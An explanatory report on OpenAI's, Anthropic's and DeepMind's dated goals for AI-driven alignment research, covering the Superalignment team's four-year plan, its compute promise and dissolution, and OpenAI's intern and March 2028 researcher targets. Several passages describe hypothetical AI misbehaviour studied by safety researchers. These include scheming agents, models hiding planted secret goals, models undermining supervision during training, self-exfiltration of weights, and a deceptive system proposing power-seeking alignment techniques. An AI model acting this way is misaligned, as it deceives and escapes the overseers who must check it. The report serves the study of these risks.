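# Stated dates and deadlines in frontier developers' plans for AI-driven alignment research

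## What a stated date in an alignment plan consists of

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a large share of that work, from proposing ideas to running and judging experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written about having AI systems do some of their safety research. OpenAI has set several dates for this. Anthropic has set dates for many of its safety goals but not for this one, and a safety plan Google DeepMind published in 2025 has no dates for it.

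Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes two kinds of alignment in his essay *An Alien Mind*. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the task at hand. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles when its instructions conflict or when it faces a situation unlike anything in its training. He means value alignment when he writes about the long-term importance of alignment research.

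A small version of automated alignment research already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the researchers built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them one known failure at a time to train out of a model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In an early trial, they had another Claude model work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. About 2,400 training examples brought that version's alignment scores close to those of the released model. But the researchers measured only the ten failures they were studying, and warn that the finding does not carry over to alignment as a whole.

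Some other terms recur in the companies' dated statements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, though each company defines the threshold differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes a plan for a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans across most fields. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed up development further.

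Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reserves it for a state in which AI agents can autonomously design and develop their own successors. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by OpenAI's definition but not by the stricter one, since Anthropic reports, as Pistillo and colleagues note, that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any part of AI research that the company measured. Two people could therefore give very different dates for recursive self-improvement only because they define it differently.

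### Why AI systems would do the research

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people will not be able to do that reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so the method will stop working where it matters most. Pachocki writes that by 2026 an AI usually does the grading, against a written specification. This saves human labour, but somebody still has to know whether the grader is right.

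In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, give it vast amounts of compute, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. Shah and colleagues also plan to use AI for part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems, because they see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at the human level and expect supervision to get harder as the gap between overseer and system widens. Pachocki adds that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

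Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out how such a programme would run. Suppose AI development is a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before:

1. Human researchers satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
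2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent 1.
3. The team combines the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2.

People do less of the work with each new generation of agents. Early on, they choose the research directions and interpret the results. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and assemble the safety assessments, while the human researchers act more like a funding body reading its grantees' reports. Humans hand over the work fully when the agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. The whole process depends on Agent 0 being sound and on each increase in capability being small enough for one agent to understand the next.

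Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that people are systematically bad at checking, such as whether a test on a weak model reveals anything about a strong one. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. A team could then end up with a convincing but wrong safety assessment.

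*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) objects more bluntly that full automation of alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the last automated researcher is the last piece of alignment work that humans do. After that, the system is either aligned or it isn't. The paper allows one possible exception, an AI that could faithfully simulate human beings and so keep getting something like human input.

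The strength of this objection depends on how much people hand over to the AI. OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision, and Pachocki wants people to stay part of the process. Supervision only works if the supervisors can keep up, though, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* points out that a fast enough process, or one that demands complex enough judgements, could push people out of the loop even when the AI is trying to help them.

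### Why the timing matters

Unlike most sciences, alignment research has a deadline, because its methods have to exist before the systems that need them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

An overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, and correcting it then would be too late to help. This makes it risky to deploy first and fix problems as they appear, although most technology improves that way. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with a less harmful error in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and then special relativity. Their mistake lasted a long time but did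 little damage.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cares about automation mainly because he thinks that working out how to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, which may have to happen very fast (*Can we safely automate alignment research*, 2025). Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research will create a feedback loop that drastically speeds up AI progress. People would then have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, and AI might have to take on more of the safety work to keep pace.

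An AI able to do serious alignment research can probably also do serious research on making AI more capable, and OpenAI wants one system to do both. Because the help and the danger arrive close together, a date for automated alignment research means little by itself. March 2028 would be comfortably early if superintelligence arrived in 2040, but possibly too late if it arrived in the summer of 2028. The useful measure is lead time, the interval between the date by which a developer means to have AI doing alignment research and the date at which people expect AGI or superintelligence. If *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* is right, human researchers have even less time, because their deadline is the day they hand the research over to AI.

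### Targets, forecasts, resource periods and capability triggers

Four kinds of statement can be read as "the company's timeline", and OpenAI's July 2023 announcement contained three of them.

A target is a date by which a company says it aims to achieve something. For example, OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, or by July 2027.

A forecast is a date by which someone expects something to happen, without committing to make it happen. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive this decade. This is a weak forecast, because "could" means that OpenAI will not have been wrong if the decade ends without superintelligence.

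A resource period is the time over which a company promises to provide money, staff or computing power. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to the problem over the next four years. This period is separate from the target, although the two are easy to confuse because they have the same length. OpenAI could use all the promised compute without solving the problem, or solve it in two years and stop using the compute.

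A capability trigger has no date and takes the form "when models can do X, we will do Y". Anthropic uses one in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals first set in February 2026. If Anthropic determines that its models could significantly help attackers make chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than any in past catastrophes, it will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. The handover that Bowkis and colleagues describe also depends on a capability trigger, since it happens once the agents are better than people at the work.

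The main reason to distinguish these statements is that they fail in different ways. A company can miss a target, a forecaster can be wrong, and a company can break a promise of resources, which outsiders could verify if they had access to its accounts. A trigger can fail because nobody notices that the capability has arrived, or because the company notices and does not act.

In practice, people often confuse goals with forecasts. When OpenAI announced its research targets in autumn 2025, The Information, a technology news site, described them as a "very specific prediction". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had contributed to the confusion. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he was asked when AGI would happen and replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded", then gave the company's goal for March 2028. That goal was something his company was trying to build,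 but a listener could easily have taken it as a forecast that AGI would arrive that month.

Specialists also report targets as expectations. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier AI companies expect to take humans out of AI research entirely between 2027 and 2028, and they cite two sources. One is a newsletter in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives his own forecast. The other is the OpenAI post that contains the March 2028 target, in which OpenAI describes a system working under human supervision rather than research without humans.

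A target carries some information about what a company expects. OpenAI is unlikely to have named March 2028 if it thought meeting that date was impossible. But companies also set targets to focus their staff or impress investors, and an ambitious target may be much earlier than the date the same people would bet on.

### The parts of a dated statement

A dated statement in an alignment plan has an event and a date. It may also include a judge, who decides whether the event happened, and a consequence if it did not. Companies usually give the event and the date but often leave out the judge and the consequence.

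In 2023 OpenAI covered all four, though in little detail. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment*, it made the machine learning and safety community the judge by requiring a solution to include evidence and arguments that would convince them. On failure, it wrote only that it hoped its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately". Anthropic judges its own progress on its roadmap goals and publishes the results. When it falls behind, it can move the date, as it did in May 2026 when it postponed a security research deadline from May 15 to September 30.

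In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September 6 post, OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward its goal of "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

The event is the hardest part to define. In the same post, OpenAI says it wants a system that can work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. Fortune (2026) described the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, and TechRadar wrote of "fully independent researchers", which is very different from a supervised system. OpenAI was more exact about the earlier stage, the "automated research intern" that it says it has already built. The intern works under human direction on clearly defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The post gives no comparable measure for the full researcher.

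OpenAI also doesn't say how good the system has to be at alignment in particular. It writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated safety or alignment researcher, which only states a possibility. The two kinds of research may not become automatable at the same time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust, while alignment research mostly lacks such quick and clear feedback. Pachocki himself says that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A system could therefore qualify as an "automated AI researcher" by finding better ways to train models while remaining bad at judging whether a safety result is meaningful.

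The date, by contrast, is precise to the month and fell eighteen months after the post. This precision is less useful than it seems, because the event is described loosely enough to give the company some room to decide whether it has happened.

OpenAI does not say who will judge whether it has met its March 2028 target for the researcher. The nearest precedent is its intern target, which OpenAI declared met "according to our measurements". If it handles the researcher the same way, OpenAI will judge its own success.

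OpenAI's target also has no stated consequence if it is missed. When Altman announced the goal, he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. He did not say what OpenAI would do then, such as whether it would hold back more capable models until the alignment research caught up. The September post does commit OpenAI to slowing or stopping development if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but that commitment has no date and does not depend on the target. It could even lead OpenAI to miss the target deliberately. If March 2028 passed without an automated researcher, outsiders would need to know why before they could tell a research failure from a decision to wait.

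## OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years

OpenAI announced its four-year goal on July 5, 2023, along with a new Superalignment team to pursue it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike gave the fullest public account of the plan soon after the announcement, in a long interview with Daniel Filan for *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP.

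### What counted as solving it

Leike used "core technical challenges" to mean the methods for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. He treated the choice of those values as a separate problem, along with misuse and governance. The system he had in mind would be vastly smarter than people, might think much faster, and could work alongside many copies of itself. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it chose to focus on superintelligence, the harder problem, rather than AGI because it did not know how fast the technology would develop.

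When Filan asked, Leike confirmed that building an automated alignment researcher was only a means to the goal. The four years also had to cover using it to work out how to align something much smarter.

Leike wanted the machine learning and safety community, not OpenAI, to judge success because it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. For the same reason, he thought his own team was badly placed to audit OpenAI. He most wanted to avoid a situation where a company has a very capable system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and every week of delay costs a lot of money. He proposed to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment.

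But OpenAI never specified who belongs to this community or how many of its members have to be convinced. Leike told Filan that experts disagree about which research directions are promising. That disagreement would probably also make it hard for them to agree that the work was finished.

### How the automated researcher would work

Leike pictured AI taking over one type of task at a time, rather than replacing employees one by one, while human researchers concentrated on the remaining tasks. To get a really large benefit, he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people do only one task in a hundred, the same group can get through roughly a hundred times as much research.

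Leike sorted the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing experiments, running them and looking at the results, which he expected the rest of the industry to automate anyway. The second included deciding which experiments would improve oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper. He saw automating this second group as his team's real job, because alignment was "still so vague and confusing" that better judgement about which directions to pursue would help a great deal.

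OpenAI described three steps for making such a system trustworthy: develop a scalable training method, validate the resulting model, and stress test the whole process.

The training step needed a way to reward good work on tasks that people struggle to judge. Leike's main answer was scalable oversight, a family of techniques in which AI helps people evaluate other AI. In the simplest version, one model writes code and a second critiques it, which helps because people are bad at spotting bugs but fairly good at recognising them once they are pointed out. The approach relies on the idea that evaluating research is easier than producing it.

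Leike proposed testing this by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and measuring how often people find it with and without AI help. Researchers can also train a copy of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, and compare its accuracy with how often the original model's critiques mention the flaw. Leike called the difference between the two the discriminator-critique gap. If the copy does much better, the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out.

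Filan objected that people reward critiques that sound right, so the training could produce a model that is very good at sounding right. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and said his team would have to measure how often it happened. He also described a preliminary experiment in which people who could not program tried to find bugs with AI assistance, but did not know enough to ask the right questions. That result is a problem for a plan in which people supervise research beyond their own understanding, and it supports the later doubts of Bowkis and colleagues about how well humans can check alignment work.

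The team's other approach to training was to supervise a model on easy problems and test whether its good behaviour generalized to hard ones. To study this, the researchers split existing datasets into easy and hard problems, counting a problem as easy if a small model could solve it.

For validation, Leike wanted tests that play no part in training, so that the training process cannot simply select models that pass them. One candidate was interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. His team had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike admitted that the explanations generally weren't very good, but the method could cover a whole model without requiring people to examine each neuron.

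In the stress test, researchers would deliberately train a misaligned model and check whether the other methods caught it. They would give the model a harmless secret goal, such as persuading a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see how much help it needed to hide that goal. Leike compared the test to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. The researchers would try to detect the misaligned model but not to repair it.

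In another footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that models might one day detect and undermine their supervision during training, and might generalize less favourably once deployed. Pachocki, Sutskever's successor, still considered generalization an open problem in 2026.

### What 20% of compute could mean

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, where compute means the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Leike said on Twitter that this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

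Compute was central to the plan because Leike wanted to "turn compute into alignment". Once an automated researcher exists, adding chips produces more research. He told Filan that OpenAI had chosen a share of compute large enough to show it was serious, but small enough that it could still train frontier models.

It is hard to say how much compute OpenAI promised, partly because accounts differed on what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder, in *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, took it to mean a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The headline of the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’* said a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which sounds like a permanent share of everything. Leike's explanation fits the narrower reading: he said that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI could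 use at the time plus everything it had put in purchase orders. When Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as OpenAI acquired more, Leike said that it depended on how things went, and that the team could ask for more.

The gap between the two readings widens as a company adds computing capacity. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and 1,000 units in 2027 (these numbers are invented). A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 20 units, or 2% of the 2027 total, while a fifth of the 2027 total would be 200 units.

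The schedule was also unclear. A source in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise until the final year.

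It is also not entirely clear who was to receive the compute. OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, with the new team as its main research bet. Most press reports treated the compute as the new team's own. Given its wording, OpenAI could argue that other teams' work counted toward the promise, but it would need to publish figures to be convincing.

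### Why Leike chose four years

Leike wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable. He also wanted results that would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast. He told Filan roughly where the project should be along the way:

- **By mid-2025**, the team would know which techniques could align an automated researcher, and would trust them enough to hand over a lot of work. Most of what remained would be engineering.
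- **By mid-2026**, the automated alignment researcher would be mostly done, if models were capable enough by then.
- **By mid-2027**, the team would have used it to solve the core technical challenges.

This left about a year for the part nobody knew how to do. Leike could justify such a short period only by assuming a huge number of automated researchers. The human team had about 20 people, and he thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years, but he expected millions of "virtual people" to join them. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week.

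The schedule also depended on capabilities that Leike's team was not trying to build. He and his colleagues had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it was not smart enough to be much use. If models were still too weak in 2027, Leike said, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", since superintelligence would be further away too. If progress was faster than expected, they might have less than four years and would have to change the plan.

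That is a sensible way to think about the problem, but it makes the deadline less firm than it looked in the announcement, because a miss caused by weak models would not have counted against the team. OpenAI would find this excuse harder to use now, since it says it already has an automated research intern.

Filan asked about the bad case, in which the models are good enough but the alignment work isn't finished. Leike answered, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He said the rest of the response would depend on the state of the world, and that OpenAI might look for a way to gain more time or change its approach.

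Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier, but gave no probability for success by the July 2027 deadline. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market on which the plan had a 15% chance of success. Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which could be a much harder question.

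His optimism came partly from the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When he started working on the method, he thought there was a reasonable chance it would fail, but human raters preferred the first versions of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained this way to follow instructions, to a base model 100 times larger. Language models also started with a lot of knowledge about what people care about, so he thought the hard part would be getting them to act on it. He also no longer needed to align superintelligence directly, only a system about as smart as himself, which he could then run in many copies.

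Much of this is evidence that people can make current models helpful. Leike said he did not consider human feedback a solution for superintelligence, but he took its success as a sign that alignment was easier than he had thought. Getting from that sign to the 85% figure requires a large inference.

### Whether the researcher would itself be dangerous

One worry about this plan is that the first automated researcher must be trustworthy before it has solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, called the plan fundamentally flawed in a Reuters story carried by the South China Morning Post, because a human-level AI could wreak havoc before anyone could compel it to work on safety. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in an opinion piece for The Information that OpenAI should pause instead.

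Leike doesn't seem to have replied to Leahy by name, but Filan put a more detailed version of the objection to him. In Filan's version, an AI that does useful alignment research has to be smart and creative, plan toward a goal by steps that aren't obvious, and understand misalignment very well. A system with all these abilities already sounds dangerous, so Filan asked what would be left for it to solve if OpenAI knew how to make it safe.

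Leike said that this was an empirical question, because nobody knew in which order models would gain their skills. Lying consistently and self-exfiltration are more frightening abilities than knowing a lot of facts. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside the developer's control. Developers can test for these dangerous abilities and compare them with how much the model helps with research. The plan works if models become good at the research before they become good at the dangerous things.

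He also thought that the researcher would not need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. Training would reward each step separately rather than rewarding the outcome of the whole project years later. This might make the system less capable, but OpenAI could accept that because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete with commercial chatbots.

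Filan saw a tension here, because working out what an aligned AI requires is a big part of alignment research, and it is difficult to automate 99.9% of the work without automating that part too. Leike replied that people could put the wider goal into the model's instructions without training it to pursue that goal over four years. That helps, but a model can still plan how to achieve a goal in its instructions. The reply also works best for short tasks. Leike spoke of optimising over a few thousand tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), but developers now want systems that work for days.

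His answer to Filan's question about what would be left to solve was more convincing. He said a superintelligence would do every kind of task, not just alignment research, and people would want far more certainty about it than tests can provide. A roughly human-level researcher would first help align a slightly better version of itself, rather than starting with a superintelligence.

Leahy's objection still applies. Leike himself warned that a deceptive system could propose alignment techniques that would give it more power once people adopted them. The two disagreed about whether anyone could detect such a system in time, and Leike's case relied on validation methods that his team had not yet developed.

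### How the team came apart

Sutskever took part in the work for less than five months. In November 2023 he voted with other members of OpenAI's board to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He formally left the company in May 2024, but Kahn's sources said he had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving.

In December 2023 the remaining researchers released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale analogy for humans supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

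In May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year plan, OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

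Four days after those posts, Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its compute budget, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

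The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman's job, which had cost the team the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the fight cannot be the only cause.

All of these people spoke anonymously. Some feared for their jobs and others for their equity, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Leike's public posts support their account of the shortage but give no figures.

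OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had answered Leike on X, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". The approach they described put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

OpenAI explained the team's closure by saying it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. There is a reasonable case for this, since safety researchers may have more influence when they work next to the people building models. Leike had told Filan that being close to other teams was one reason to do the work at OpenAI. But the change also left no single group responsible for the July 2027 goal.

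### Since the dissolution

The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to an April 2026 summary by Tech Brew. That is well below the 5% a year required by even a modest reading of the promise. It is consistent with a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team long before then. The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its own figures.

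The New Yorker's reporters also asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. An OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

The team came up again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever, who had since founded a competing AI company, testified on May 11 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). No testimony about the 20% figure is known. OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to AGI alignment for TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

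The jury sided with OpenAI, KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The company's lawyers were answering the claim that it had promised to remain a nonprofit, so the verdict does not show whether OpenAI kept its promise about compute.

Another 20% figure appeared in the news that August, when OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is the extra compute used to monitor OpenAI's AI systems, not a renewal of the 2023 promise to fund alignment research.

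OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the July 2027 deadline. In September 2026 the original announcement was still on its website, with no note changing or retiring the goal. OpenAI is not known to have renewed the deadline or set a new one for the same goal. Its March 2028 target is for an automated AI researcher, which in the 2023 plan was only the tool for solving superintelligence alignment.

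As of early December 2026, seven of the 48 months remain. Both of Leike's intermediate dates have passed, and OpenAI has not publicly claimed to have solved the core technical challenges. Leike said the company would have to tell the public if it missed the goal, but he left two and a half years ago, and OpenAI does not appear to have said who would make that announcement now.

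## OpenAI's targets of September 2026 and March 2028 for an automated researcher

OpenAI announced its current dates in a livestream on October 28, 2025, seventeen months after it closed the Superalignment team. Pachocki presented the research plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, he said OpenAI intended to have a system as capable as a research intern by September 2026, which would significantly speed up human research. By March 2028, it intended to have a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects. He expected to get there by continuing to scale deep learning, particularly by giving models more computing power while they work on a problem so they can reason for longer.

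"AI researcher" usually means a person, so Pachocki added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported.

Altman hedged when he introduced the September 2026 goal, telling viewers "we think it is plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, is more definite than the article, which reported that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems.

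Altman then posted a recap on X, where he called both dates "internal goals" and wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. He warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet the goals, but thought the possible effects were so large that the public should know what the company was attempting.

In the recap, Altman also forecast that AI systems might make small new discoveries in 2026 and could be making big ones in 2028. OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion, and he wrote that the company was comfortable with this because of the growth in capability and revenue it expected. Commitments on that scale are some evidence that OpenAI believed its roadmap, but they also gave it a reason to sound confident, since it needed to convince investors.

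### A date in place of a definition of AGI

Altman declined to name a date for AGI on the livestream, saying it would be a "process over a number of years". He wanted OpenAI to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar.

Setting dates for an automated researcher rather than for AGI has some merit. People have argued for years about what counts as AGI without settling it. A system that does AI research is narrower, and it produces code and experiments that other people can examine. The ability to do AI research is also the one to watch if the main worry is AI speeding up its own development.

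But targeting an automated researcher instead of AGI only helps if OpenAI defines "automated researcher", and thirteen months later it does not appear to have published a testable definition. A system could also be excellent at machine learning research and poor at law or teaching, in which case OpenAI would meet its target without having built AGI by most definitions.

### How the wording of the 2028 target changed

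About six months before the intern was due, an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had reached that milestone (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, edited transcript published by The Transcript Desk). Pachocki said he distinguished an intern from a fully automated researcher by how long the system can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. A person might give an intern a particular technical idea for improving a model, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. He did not expect to have a system in 2026 that could simply be told "Go solve alignment".

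This scale is useful, but Pachocki didn't say where the 2028 target falls on it. He didn't say how many days or months the full researcher should be able to work alone, or give an example of the vaguest instruction it should be able to follow.

Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave the next version on June 8, 2026, in *Built for broad benefit*, an essay on OpenAI's plans. They listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals, but tied March 2028 to an "internal belief" about how much of OpenAI's research AI might be doing by then. In its September 6 post, OpenAI again tied March 2028 to the automated researcher, which it described as a system that works under human supervision.

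| Version | Wording for March 2028 | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's recap, October 2025 | "a true automated AI researcher" | OpenAI has a system that deserves to be called a researcher. In The Decoder's account, it runs projects independently. |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | "a significant fraction of our research" done by AI, working with OpenAI's staff | AI does a large share of OpenAI's research alongside people. No single system has to qualify as a researcher. |
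| OpenAI, September 2026 | "an automated AI researcher", able to "work under human supervision" | OpenAI has a system that advances both deep learning and alignment while people supervise it. |

The June wording is much the weakest of these because it is a forecast rather than a target, and Altman and Pachocki wrote only that OpenAI "may" reach this point. They also didn't say how to measure the fraction. If the measure is working time, OpenAI reached this point almost immediately. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, so agents accounted for about three quarters of the total, though OpenAI does not claim that they were doing three quarters of the research.

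The differences could matter a lot in March 2028. If agents then run nearly all of OpenAI's experiments but people still choose every project, OpenAI would have met the June version of the target and probably the September one, but it would not have the independent researcher that The Decoder described. If OpenAI instead has a system that can carry out a whole project alone, but rarely uses it because nobody can monitor it well enough, the company could say it had met the October target even though AI did only a small fraction of its research. Whether that system met the September target would depend on what "under human supervision" requires.

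OpenAI has not explained the changes. The retreat may be smaller than it looks, because "fully autonomous" is The Decoder's description and Altman didn't mention supervision in his recap. Still, the company put more emphasis on people as the year went on. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and dangerous. Keeping people in charge may well be the better plan, but it also makes the target easier to meet, because the supervisors can make the hardest judgements.

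### The claim that OpenAI has built the intern

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, with work lasting a few days. It appears to have first published this definition on September 6, 2026, in the post where it declared the target met. Neither Altman's recap nor The Decoder's report of the livestream includes the definition.

The definition fits what Pachocki had said in the spring, so OpenAI probably did not invent it to match its results. But nobody outside the company could have used it to predict whether OpenAI would pass. It also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. An agent that completes one in ten three-day tasks "can" carry out such tasks in some sense, but few people would accept that success rate from an intern. The post also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Altman's recap.

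Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and use at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

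The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday comes from the same usage data. OpenAI added up how long the agents ran and divided by a standard eight-hour day. Four agents running for eight hours count as four agent-workdays even if the researcher discards everything they produce, so the figure doesn't measure how much research the agents accomplished. The ratio was still below one before June, so use grew very fast over the summer.

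OpenAI also counted experiments, and in August each active experimenter ran more than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, and that alone would probably have led its researchers to run more experiments.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification of AI research work from Epoch AI, a research institute. The classification covers deciding what to work on, designing, building and running experiments, and analysing and communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring training runs. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and other teams saw fewer people at theirs. High-level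 planning remained a minimal share of the agents' work.

The most relevant evidence is how often agents finish the tasks people give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether researchers' tasks from January to July succeeded and to estimate how long each would have taken a person, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

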